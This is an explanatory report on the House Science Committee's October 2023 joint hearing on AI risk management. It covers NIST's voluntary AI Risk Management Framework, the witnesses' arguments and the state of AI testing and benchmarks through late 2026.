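# The House Science Committee's October 2023 hearing on AI risk management

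## The hearing, its witnesses and the law behind it

On 18 October 2023, two subcommittees of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) held a joint hearing on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Its title was "Balancing Knowledge and Governance: Foundations for Effective Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence". Much of the testimony concerned the immaturity of methods for testing AI systems and a voluntary guide to AI risk that a federal measurement agency had published that January.

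Two Republicans chaired the subcommittees, Jay Obernolte of California for Investigations and Oversight and Mike Collins of Georgia for Research and Technology. The ranking members, who are the senior members from the minority party, were Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina for oversight and Haley Stevens of Michigan for research.

The House Science Committee's web page for the hearing, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), lists four witnesses and the posts they held at the time. Elham Tabassi, the only government official among them, was associate director for emerging technologies in the Information Technology Laboratory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and led the agency's work on trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios was managing director of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for AI developers and tests their models. Emily M. Bender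 was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Caleb Watney was co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress, a think tank he co-founded.

Two of the four witnesses had a stake in the subject. Tabassi was describing her own agency's work. Kratsios (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, told members that Scale fine-tuned, attacked or evaluated nearly all of the leading large language models, so a federal push for more testing would probably have brought the company business. He had previously served as US chief technology officer in the White House and as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and had helped design the Trump administration's American AI Initiative of 2019. In January 2026 he again testified to a subcommittee under Obernolte, this time as the White House's science and technology director (Tech Policy Press, *OSTP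 Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*).

### What a hearing can do, and what NIST can do

Congress holds hearings to collect information and put it on the record. Witnesses submit written testimony, deliver a shorter version aloud and take questions from members, who may send more in writing afterwards. A hearing cannot change the law or give an agency new powers or money. That requires a bill passed by both chambers and, ordinarily, signed by the president, and separate appropriations committees draft the spending bills. Hearings give members material for bills and let them check how agencies are carrying out existing laws. The *Congressional Oversight Manual*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) guide for members and their staff, quotes Woodrow Wilson's view from 1885 that vigilant oversight of the administration was "quite as important as lawmaking". The October hearing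 was partly oversight and partly preparation for new legislation, since NIST's guide was the product of a law the committee had written and members were weighing what to write next.

The House had no Speaker on the Wednesday of the hearing and could pass little. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2023) shows that another vote to elect one failed that day. Hakeem Jeffries received 212 votes and Jim Jordan 199, with the rest scattered, and a majority required 218. The digest also lists an AI hearing that day, on data, held by a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee. Several committees wanted a role in AI policy, and each approached it through the agencies and laws under its jurisdiction.

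For the Science Committee, that mainly meant NIST. The agency is part of the Department of Commerce and has no regulatory power. Tabassi (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, described its mission as promoting American innovation and competitiveness "by advancing measurement science, standards, and technology". Measurement science is the study of how to measure a property reliably, so that different testers get comparable results. NIST has applied it to software since the 1960s, when its staff began evaluating automated fingerprint identification.

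NIST's guidelines are voluntary, so the agency relies on making them useful. It invites companies, universities, other agencies and advocacy groups to help draft them, then publishes the results. Tabassi argued that this open process is why federal agencies, firms, schools and state governments trust NIST's documents and use them widely. That may well be right for cybersecurity, where she could point to a well-known NIST framework. But in both cybersecurity and AI, a NIST guideline becomes binding only if someone else makes it so, for instance a regulator who adopts it in a rule or a government buyer who writes it into a contract.

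### From the 2020 Act to the framework

The hearing centered on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write it. Congress passed that law as Division E of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. Congress often attaches smaller bills to the defense authorization act because it passes one nearly every year.

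The 2020 Act dealt mostly with research and coordination. It set up a White House office to coordinate AI policy across agencies. It directed the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to support work on trustworthy AI, teaching from school to graduate level, and fellowships in technology ethics. It also told the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, to develop AI tools and make them more reliable. NIST's duties under the Act included developing the risk framework. Nothing in the members' or witnesses' descriptions suggests that the Act required anything of private companies, and the framework was voluntary.

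NIST started work on the framework in July 2021. It held workshops, issued a formal request for information, and circulated a concept paper and drafts for comment before releasing version 1.0 in January 2023. This was a success compared with other federal AI mandates. Kratsios cited a Stanford study which found that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements under two executive orders on AI and a different law, the AI in Government Act. He argued that policymakers should finish implementing existing law before adding to it. The figure partly supports him because it shows that agencies were slow, which is a reason to press them. But it is weak evidence on whether the existing requirements would have been enough if agencies had met them all.

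### Two earlier hearings

The committee had followed the framework from draft to publication. On 29 September 2022, four months before the framework's release and when Democrats held the House, Stevens chaired a Research and Technology hearing whose printed record is the House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). Tabassi also testified at that hearing, as chief of staff of the same laboratory, alongside a computing dean from Georgia Tech, an official of the US Chamber of Commerce and the founder of the company Credo AI. Stevens noted that the committee had led the development of the 2020 Act, and spoke of AI systems that had treated disadvantaged people unfairly in credit and housing. Her Republican counterpart, Randy Feenstra of Iowa, said Congress first had to define what makes AI safe and trustworthy, and suggested starting with accuracy, privacy and reliability. The two largely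 agreed, and both looked to NIST for standards and ways of evaluating systems.

OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the House majority changed. On 22 June 2023 the full committee met under its new chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, for the hearing printed as the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The witnesses included the heads of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, but no NIST official appeared. Lucas asked the broader question of how Congress could support AI innovation in the national interest, and spent a good part of his opening on competition with China. But he also promised that the committee would keep building on the 2020 Act "to establish and promote technical standards for trustworthy AI", and he expected several more hearings.

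Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said in June that AI regulation might be necessary, but that the country was only beginning to understand how the systems work and how to govern them. She hoped Congress would move quickly past fact-finding, and argued that in the meantime it could at least pay for the research and train the workforce. The October hearing addressed that lack of understanding and brought Tabassi back to defend the framework, which was by then finished.

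### What the committee set out to ask

Before a hearing, committee staff usually write a charter, a background paper for members. The House Science Committee's nine-page charter for the October hearing, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), states that the purpose was to examine the research, testing and use of methods for managing AI risks, and to find the "research and methodological gaps" where more investment was needed. In a newsletter the next month, NIST (2023) described the purpose more narrowly, as a discussion of its own efforts to make AI more trustworthy.

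The staff listed eight questions. Four covered what universities, companies and government were already doing, which methods and standards existed, where the gaps were, and which technical problems researchers would have to solve before AI could be governed well. Two were about funding, for trustworthy AI and for science education, and one was about how foreign rules influence American policy. Only one directly concerned federal power: "What role should the federal government play in oversight of AI systems?"

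A list like this tends to suggest that knowledge should come before rules. Lucas (2023), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, said so explicitly, warning against rushing to regulate before Congress knew what tools and resources it needed. This emphasis partly reflects jurisdiction. The Science Committee oversees research agencies, while consumer protection, product liability and civil rights belong mainly to other committees, and a panel tends to ask about what it can act on. Still, some questions received little attention as a result, such as whether existing law already covered the harms AI was causing and whether anyone was enforcing it.

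In the charter, staff wrote that AI systems could already do immediate harm when people deployed them badly, and that the speed of development also brought long-term and structural risks. They described four problems. Nobody could easily explain how advanced systems reached their decisions. Generative models, which produce text and images, made up plausible falsehoods. Bias could enter through institutions, data or human judgment. A shortage of computing power concentrated talent and research in a few large companies, and left federal agencies with demand for computing that was often three or four times the supply. Unlike the other problems, this shortage affects who can study AI at all. The charter's remedies included NIST's framework and watermarks for AI-generated images, but staff warned that standard tests for generative AI were still missing.

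The staff took a firmer line on technical standards, which are agreed specifications or test methods. They wrote that most countries set standards from the top down, led by government, while the United States sets them from the bottom up, led by industry, with companies taking part voluntarily. Firms and other interested parties send experts to bodies such as the IEEE, an association of engineers, to negotiate a text that most of them can accept. NIST takes part as well, coordinating the government's contribution and supplying definitions, data and test facilities. It was also trying to align the AI RMF with the work of ISO and IEC, the main international standards organizations. The staff credited the market-driven system with competition, transparency and "the best possible outcomes", but gave no evidence for the last claim. The system draws on engineers inside the companies, who know the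 technology best, but those companies will also have to meet the standard, which gives them a reason to keep it light.

### The autumn of 2023

The subcommittees met during an unusually busy period for AI policy. On 21 July the White House had announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to have both employees and outsiders red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, including Kratsios's employer, Scale AI, five weeks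 before he appeared at the hearing.

These promises relied on methods whose gaps the subcommittees were about to examine. A company could truthfully report that it had red-teamed a model, but an outsider would have had no common standard for judging how well it had done so.

Other governments were moving toward binding rules. In June, the European Parliament had adopted its version of the EU AI Act, which set stricter duties for riskier systems, but the Act was not yet final. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August, included bans on politically subversive content, and the committee's staff judged them among the strictest of their kind. Britain, which had declared a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety in November.

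There were also rival efforts within Washington. Lucas complained that senators were making an "end run around the normal committee process" by meeting large technology companies in private. On 30 October, twelve days after the hearing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave NIST new tasks. When the witnesses wrote their testimony, NIST's main AI assignment from the government was still the one in the 2020 Act.

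### The record of the hearing

The committee eventually publishes a printed volume with a full transcript for most of its hearings. The volume for the September 2022 hearing has about 25 pages of discussion between members and witnesses, and the one for June 2023 has about 30. Both also include witnesses' answers to members' later written questions. A hearing held three weeks before the October one was also published, as the House Science Committee's *A review of science and technology activities at the Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). No such volume has been found for the 18 October hearing, nor have any written answers from its four witnesses. The committee's page for the hearing has a video, the charter and the Republican opening statements, but no transcript.

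Accounts of the hearing thus rest on prepared texts. The witnesses' texts are detailed, and Watney posted his full written testimony online two days after the hearing in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (Watney, 2023). The members' statements are shorter and need a little more care. *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (Lofgren, 2023) and *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (Foushee, 2023) give the remarks "as prepared", which may differ from what the two members said in the room, and Lucas submitted his statement for the record. The trade news site MeriTalk reported on the hearing, but its quotations from Tabassi and Kratsios follow their written testimony almost word for word. The prepared texts do not include the questioning, where a member might have pressed Tabassi on whether a voluntary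 framework was enough, or Kratsios on who should pay for the testing he recommended.

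## What NIST's voluntary framework asks, and whether it is enough

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes how an organization should make decisions about AI risk, but leaves the decisions themselves to the organization. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. NIST wrote the framework for organizations of any size in any sector, whatever their AI systems do. Tabassi called this design "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic" in her testimony to the House Science Committee.

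### Functions, characteristics and companion documents

The core of the framework has four functions. "Govern" covers the organization as a whole, including its policies, training and who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it might harm. "Measure" means testing the system and tracking its risks over time. "Manage" means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead with the system at all. NIST expects most users to start with "govern" and then "map", but they can work in any order and should return to each function as the system and its setting change.

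Each function is divided into desired outcomes, for a total of 72. One is that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and another is that somebody can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST states that the outcomes are not a checklist, and organizations may pick those that suit their needs and resources. A company that reports using the AI RMF may therefore have done a lot or fairly little.

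Much of the measuring concerns what NIST calls trustworthiness characteristics, the properties that a trustworthy AI system has. Such a system is:

- valid and reliable, so that it does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safe for people, property and the environment
- secure against unauthorized access, and resilient when something unexpected happens
- accountable and transparent, so that people can get information about it and its outputs
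- explainable and interpretable
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias kept in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, since a system that gives wrong answers is bad even if it is secure and private. It also separates terms that people often confuse, such as explainability (how a system reached its output) and interpretability (what the output means for the person using it). The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data is scarce.

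By the time of the hearing, NIST had added to the framework a playbook of suggested actions for reaching each outcome and a roadmap of further work that NIST or others could do. It had also opened an online resource center in March 2023, with a glossary and a collection of measurement methods, and planned to add a tracker of AI standards. Washington Technology's *NIST plans new risk evaluation methods and standards tracking for AI* quotes Tabassi telling members that small and medium-sized businesses in particular needed this help.

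Generative AI needed more work, so NIST set up a public working group of volunteers in June 2023. By October it had about 1,000 participants, who were helping to write four sets of guidelines. These covered testing generative models before release, tracing the origin of digital content, disclosing incidents, and governing generative systems.

### A diagnostic tool and a film recommender

In his testimony to the House Science Committee, Kratsios contrasted AI medical diagnostics, which he wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test stringently, with an algorithm that recommends films. Suppose a hospital is considering software that flags possible tumors on scans, a streaming service is building a film recommender, and both follow NIST's framework.

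Under the govern function, the hospital and the streaming service would both keep an inventory of their AI systems, name the people responsible and record their legal duties. The hospital's duties would include any FDA requirements, and it would also need a plan in case the vendor's software failed. The streaming service could do much less. The framework ties the amount of effort to an organization's risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims.

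Under the map function, the hospital would write down which patients the software is for, who would act on its flags and what would happen if it missed a tumor. A missed tumor can kill, and NIST reserves its "most urgent prioritization" for risks of serious injury or death. A bad recommendation from the streaming service usually does little harm. But the recommender learns from people's viewing histories and affects what they watch, and NIST gives personal data and effects on people as reasons to consider a higher priority, so the service would still need to examine privacy. By the end of this stage, each organization should know enough to decide initially whether to proceed.

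Under the "measure" function, the hospital would test the software on scans like its own, count missed tumors and false alarms separately, and check whether errors affected some groups of patients more than others. It would involve people who had not built the software and record any risk it could not measure. Under "manage", it would compare the software with alternatives that do not use AI, such as a second radiologist, and decide whether to go ahead. If it did, it would monitor the results, let doctors override the software and tell affected people about errors.

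The framework gives no guidance on how many missed tumors are too many. NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Two hospitals could get the same test results and make opposite decisions about buying the software, and both would have followed the framework. It also does not settle whether to prefer an accurate model that nobody can interpret or a less accurate one that doctors can follow. NIST wants organizations to resolve such tradeoffs openly and be able to justify the result.

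The framework comes closest to a hard limit in its passage on unacceptable risk. NIST says development and deployment should stop in cases such as when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organization can manage the risk. However, the organization that wants to use the system also decides whether the risk is unacceptable.

NIST has good reason not to specify an error rate. As Tabassi told members, tolerance for error falls as the possible harm rises, so no single rate could suit both a hospital's software for detecting tumors and a streaming service's software for recommending films. NIST tells organizations to follow existing legal and professional limits where there are any, and to set a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. The FDA could supply a limit for the hospital. The streaming service has no obvious equivalent, which matters little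 for films but more when similar software chooses what people see on social media.

### One framework, or rules for each use

Lofgren asked whether a single governance framework could work for AI, or whether governance should differ by sector or use. She mentioned proposals to control the technology itself, such as by licensing it, but thought the aim should be to reduce harm from its use. She noted that context is important in the NIST framework and suspected that it should be in regulation too. The credit and housing harms that Stevens had raised at the 2022 hearing also came from particular uses.

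Kratsios argued more firmly for the use-case approach, with rules specific to each sector and the rigor of testing matched to the risk. He pointed out that nearly every industry already tests products before selling them, and that the White House budget office had told agencies to separate acceptable risks from those whose expected costs exceed their benefits. In this view, a new AI regulator would duplicate the work of agencies that already understand medicine or banking.

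The two approaches are more compatible than Lofgren's question suggests, because the NIST framework supplies a common process and a sector's rules can set the limits. NIST also provides for "profiles", which adapt the framework to one setting, such as hiring, or to a technology used across sectors, such as large language models.

General-purpose models are hard to regulate under the use-case approach. The same chatbot can answer a medical question, draft a lease and write code, so its developer has no single sector regulator. A rule that bound only a hospital using the chatbot would make the hospital responsible for a product it could not properly inspect. NIST warned that developers often do not know how customers will use a system and may not be open about how they measured its risks, and that customers may not recognize the risks of their own use.

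Kratsios's own proposals went beyond use cases, suggesting that the Department of Energy's national laboratories could assess the risks of frontier models, which means testing the technology before anyone has settled on a use. The use-case approach seems right for deciding how much error to accept, but it needs something like this testing alongside it.

### The 40 percent figure

Kratsios argued for carrying out existing law first, partly because of the Stanford finding about 45 legal requirements. The published study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), is a little more cautious, reporting that fewer than 40 percent "could be verified as having been implemented" from public sources. The searches took place in October and November 2022, so the figure was almost a year old at the hearing, and agencies may have met some requirements without publishing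 evidence of it.

Because the study also left out the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the law behind the AI RMF, its figure does not cover NIST's work on the framework. All the requirements it counted applied to government, so the figure is weak evidence on whether companies need more rules.

One of the detailed findings is awkward for Kratsios, who drew the lesson that Congress should wait. A 2019 executive order required agencies to publish plans describing their approach to regulating AI, but about 88 percent of the agencies it probably covered had not done so. The use-case approach depends on such agencies. Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, and recommended that Congress provide more resources if capacity was the problem. That would require new legislation or new money.

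Agencies did better in the next round. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, looked at newer requirements as of October 2024. It found that 86 percent of large agencies had filed either a plan to comply with the budget office's new guidance on using AI or a statement about whether they used AI. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the earlier plans. The comparison is rough because the duties and the sets of agencies differ, and the follow-up did not recheck the original 45 requirements.

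Agencies can also meet the requirement to file a plan without giving much detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how they worked. Stanford HAI's tracker for Executive Order 14110, one of the directives behind the new requirements, stopped after President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

### What Bender wanted the law to require

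Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, asked for regulation that "shores up our rights". She wanted people always to know when they were looking at machine-made text or images, and when software had played a part in a decision about them. Developers would have to disclose what data they trained a system on and how well it performed. A clearly identified person or organization should be accountable for any harm from each output, and people harmed should have recourse. She also asked for public funding for research on the social effects of technology.

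Most of this has some counterpart in the AI RMF. NIST recommends documenting tests and their limits, assigning responsibility, and giving users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. But a company can ignore these recommendations, or write the documents and never use them. For example, a careful lender following the framework would offer an appeal to someone it turned down after software scored the application. Bender's proposals would require every lender to offer one, and the applicant would know that software was involved. NIST acknowledged part of this problem in the framework, writing that using it would not by itself give organizations the right incentives.

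Those on Kratsios's side reply that much of the necessary law already exists. Tabassi noted that some discrimination by AI systems may violate federal civil rights laws, and Bender's own list of important questions about automation included which existing regulations apply to the activities where people use it. Using software does not excuse a lender that discriminates illegally.

This reply is strong on accountability in regulated fields but weaker on disclosure. Loan applicants can hardly challenge a biased system if they do not know the lender used one, and regulators can hardly challenge it if nobody recorded how it performed. Rules on disclosure and documentation would make existing law easier to use, and they are compatible with Kratsios's argument for sector regulators.

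Bender did not say whether the duties on her list should vary with the stakes, so the film recommender would apparently have the same duties as the diagnostic tool. NIST recognized that transparency takes resources and can expose trade secrets, and that smaller organizations may face different challenges from large ones. Legislators would have to decide which systems to exempt, and Kratsios's grading by risk is the obvious way to do that.

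### The framework in December 2026

NIST has added to the framework since the hearing but appears not to have replaced version 1.0. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST released a profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024, also voluntary, that suggests actions for the risks particular to that technology.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's resource center still listed a revised version as in progress. The clearest target in version 1.0 is a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, under the govern function. An item on the environmental impact of training models may also be at risk. Such cuts would narrow the range of harms the framework prompts organizations to look for, but would not change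 its voluntary status or who sets the risk tolerance. NIST had separately planned a full review, with outside comment, by 2028.

NIST has released other guidance piecemeal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists a draft NIST cybersecurity profile for AI that was open for comment from December 2025 to January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and of defenses against those attacks.

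Incident disclosure, one of the four subjects the working group took up in 2023, remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people. Its list of future work still includes sharing information about incidents and clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

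Evidence on adoption is thin. Tabassi told the subcommittees that organizations at home and abroad were taking up the framework, and cited a NIST web page of outside perspectives on it. By January 2025 there were also Japanese and Arabic translations and a State Department guide that applied risk management to AI and human rights (NIST, 2025). These are signs of interest, but they do not show how many companies follow the framework or whether the companies that follow it run safer systems. In 2023 NIST promised to work on ways to measure the framework's effectiveness, but no results seem to have appeared.

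Sector regulators have begun to fill in some of what the framework leaves open. In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, produced a framework with illustrative risk tiers to help examiners judge how banks use AI. Regulation of generative AI in medicine, Kratsios's example, has moved more slowly. In October 2026 Stanford HAI published its scholars' response to an FDA request for feedback on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

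Coverage is weakest in some of the areas where failure would do the most harm. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky published on 3 December 2026, found that few guardrails had emerged for AI in critical infrastructure. Much as Kratsios did, it contrasted an AI error at a bank, which might produce a needless fraud alert, with one at an electric or water utility, which might cut off the supply. NIST is planning a profile of the AI RMF for operators of critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

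## What could not yet be measured

Following the AI RMF requires testing AI systems, but good tests were scarce in October 2023. Tabassi told the House Science Committee that each trustworthiness characteristic requires "its own portfolio of measurements and evaluations", and that NIST was doing only a small part of the research needed. Two other witnesses and the committee's staff described much the same gap, which makes the claim more credible coming from an official with a budgetary reason to make it.

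### Many properties, few good tests

A system can do well on one property, such as security, and badly on another, such as privacy. To test software that flags tumors, a security specialist might alter scans slightly to see whether the result changes, while a privacy specialist would try to extract patients' records from the model. NIST had a public testbed, Dioptra, for studying attacks on AI systems, and had co-sponsored a US-UK prize competition on privacy technology. Fairness was harder to measure. Tabassi said that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and uses, and that existing methods mostly addressed computational causes of bias, such as unrepresentative data. They tended to leave out the institutions and people around the system. The vocabulary also needed work, and a joint US-EU group had only recently issued a list of 65 key terms.

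Tabassi also warned that accuracy alone cannot show whether an organization should deploy a system. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a tumor. Software that never flags anyone is right about 99 percent of them but misses all ten tumors. A tester has to count each kind of error separately and consider how much harm it could do.

Watney concentrated on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many were simple multiple-choice tests that new models soon aced. Comparisons between leading models were unreliable, and a company could choose the benchmark or testing method that made its own model look best. Few benchmarks covered open-ended work, specialized jobs in particular industries or tasks that people and software do together. He thought this was one reason policy debates went badly, since observers disagreed about both what models could already do and where the technology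 was going.

The House Science Committee's staff said generative AI lacked standard tests because the technology was new and changing quickly. They considered Stanford's HELM the most extensive effort so far. It scores language models on many measures, including accuracy, bias and fairness. The staff also argued that audits could not become routine until people agreed on what counts as bias or harm and how to check for it. That seems right for a general audit of a chatbot, but less convincing for lending or hiring, where an auditor could start from the partial definition in discrimination law.

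Watney's complaint about short-lived benchmarks has held up well. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent. The newer model could use tools, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but in under two years models had closed most of the gap to a perfect score on a test built to be extremely hard.

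### The face recognition test as a model

Watney wanted tests of bias and inaccuracy to work more like NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which committee staff also called a gold standard. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports results from the part that searches for one face among many. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs without inspecting its code. NIST loads a gallery of up to 12 million people, with one mugshot of each, and gives the program new photos to search for. NIST has identity records for the photos, so it can mark every answer right or wrong. The developers never receive the photos, so they cannot train on them.

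The program gives faces in the gallery a similarity score and ranks them. It can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the person being searched for is in the gallery but the program does not return the right face, and a false positive occurs when the person is absent but the program returns somebody anyway. The operator sets a threshold, and the program discards any match that scores below it. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more misses, so neither error rate means much without the other.

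In the 2021 results, error rates depended heavily on the threshold and the type of photo. With no threshold and a human reviewing the candidates, the best programs failed to rank the right face first in only about 0.1 percent of searches. When the operator allowed only one false positive per 1,000 searches, the two best programs missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people they should have found, and the other leading programs missed more than 8 percent. On photos from kiosks, which often cropped the face or caught people looking down, error rates were often above 20 percent even for the more accurate programs. A vendor could have truthfully quoted the 0.1 percent figure to a customer whose kiosk photos would produce error rates above 20 percent.

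Small error rates also add up in a large gallery. NIST ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in the gallery, which required almost 4 trillion comparisons between faces. At a false positive rate of 1 in 400 searches, about 828 of them would return a wrong person. That is roughly one error per 5 billion comparisons, but an operator who ran a million such searches would still get 2,500 false leads.

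NIST publishes the results with developers' names. In March 2026, for example, Biometric Update reported that Iris ID ranked 112th in its best category, among more than 350 programs in a related test that compares two photos. Its program missed 1.08 percent of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

Watney argued that a public ranking like this pushes companies to improve. Accuracy has risen. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15 percent for a program from NEC at one false positive per 1,000 searches, although the photos may not match those behind the 2021 figures. It is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed. Developers told NIST that their gains up to 2021 came from deep neural networks, which transformed image recognition generally.

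Even this test does not settle whether to use a system. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a slide presentation, stressed that NIST's benchmarks are not a certification and that the threshold implements the owner's policy. He also showed that, at the same threshold, one program's false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

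The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A lower error rate might have prevented her arrest, but so might an officer who checked the video. Her case supports Tabassi's point about accuracy, and it comes from the field where NIST's measurements are strongest.

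### Where a general chatbot differs

Requests to a chatbot usually have no single correct answer. A face recognition system can be scored on whether it correctly judges that two photos show the same person, but there are many acceptable ways to summarize a contract or advise a worried patient, and expert graders may disagree about which are good. Testers can write questions with one correct answer, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but these measure something narrower than what most people use a chatbot for.

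A chatbot also has no single threshold to adjust. It can state a falsehood, reveal personal data, help someone do harm or refuse a harmless request, and reducing one of these failures may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. The closest equivalent is how readily it refuses requests, since a developer can accept more needless refusals in exchange for fewer dangerous answers. A tester still has to decide which requests are dangerous.

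Hidden test data and public rankings are easier to copy. Once benchmark questions are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then partly reflect memorization. NIST (2026) addressed this in July by launching AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program that runs models on data their developers have not seen, scores them all the same way, and will publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. This is close to what Watney requested, but the program started with only three tests and one model's results, and it aims to eventually include hundreds of tasks.

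The program's first three subjects are quantum dots, genomics data and video events, all far from everyday conversation. NIST also cautions in its *FAQs* on the program that results on its tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. A customer for face recognition can at least compare the test photos with those taken at the border or in the store, but nobody has an equally good description of everything people ask a chatbot to do.

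### Newer guidance on testing

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released draft guidance on the more basic problem of how to run and report a benchmark. The guidance covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it and analyzing the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". More than two years after the hearing, this assessment was still close to what the committee's staff had written.

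NIST's *New Report*, a companion publication on statistics from February, explains that evaluators often give one accuracy figure without deciding whether it measures the model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually want the wider figure, which is less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions.

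Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80 percent. If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200, or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95 percent range runs from about 74 to 86 percent. A rival that scored 83 percent did better on this benchmark but may not be better at questions of this kind. NIST found in its own data that some pairs of models could differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

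NIST tested its methods on 22 leading AI models and three common benchmarks. It recommended a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model, which can give narrower ranges of uncertainty but relies on more assumptions. On one science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. Different things may be hard for people and for AI models, or the writers may have mislabeled their questions. In either case, it is risky to assume that an AI model has an expert's knowledge because it correctly answers a question marked "expert".

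Better statistics cannot fix a benchmark that tests the wrong thing, and the guidance still has large gaps. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document from July, does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret its results or red-team a system's safeguards. It also omits tests of AI agents, though it refers readers to other guidance on those. The first activities of ARIA, a separate NIST program, were to examine the risks and impacts of large language models. That is closer to the testing Tabassi promised in 2023, which would look for harms in context before deployment.

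### Bender's objection

Bender raised a problem that more benchmarks might not solve. She described ChatGPT as a model of its training text, whose only task is to repeatedly produce a likely next word. Readers make sense of language by imagining what the writer meant, which was safe until recently because coherent text came from people. They read a chatbot's output the same way, and so credit the software with an understanding that she thought it did not have.

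Bender compared using ChatGPT to playing with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to yes-or-no questions. "Signs point to yes" makes no sense as an answer to "What should I have for lunch?", so players learn to ask only questions that fit the answers. Bender argued that people adapt their prompts to ChatGPT in a similar way. She thought that translating English descriptions into computer code strengthened the illusion of understanding, because a person has to understand the problem to do this and observers assume that the machine does too.

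Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. It is in doubt if a tester fills gaps in an answer or rewords a question until the reply seems sensible, because the score then partly reflects the tester's work. It is also in doubt if people use skill at translation or coding as evidence of understanding, because they are assuming that machines translate and code the way people do.

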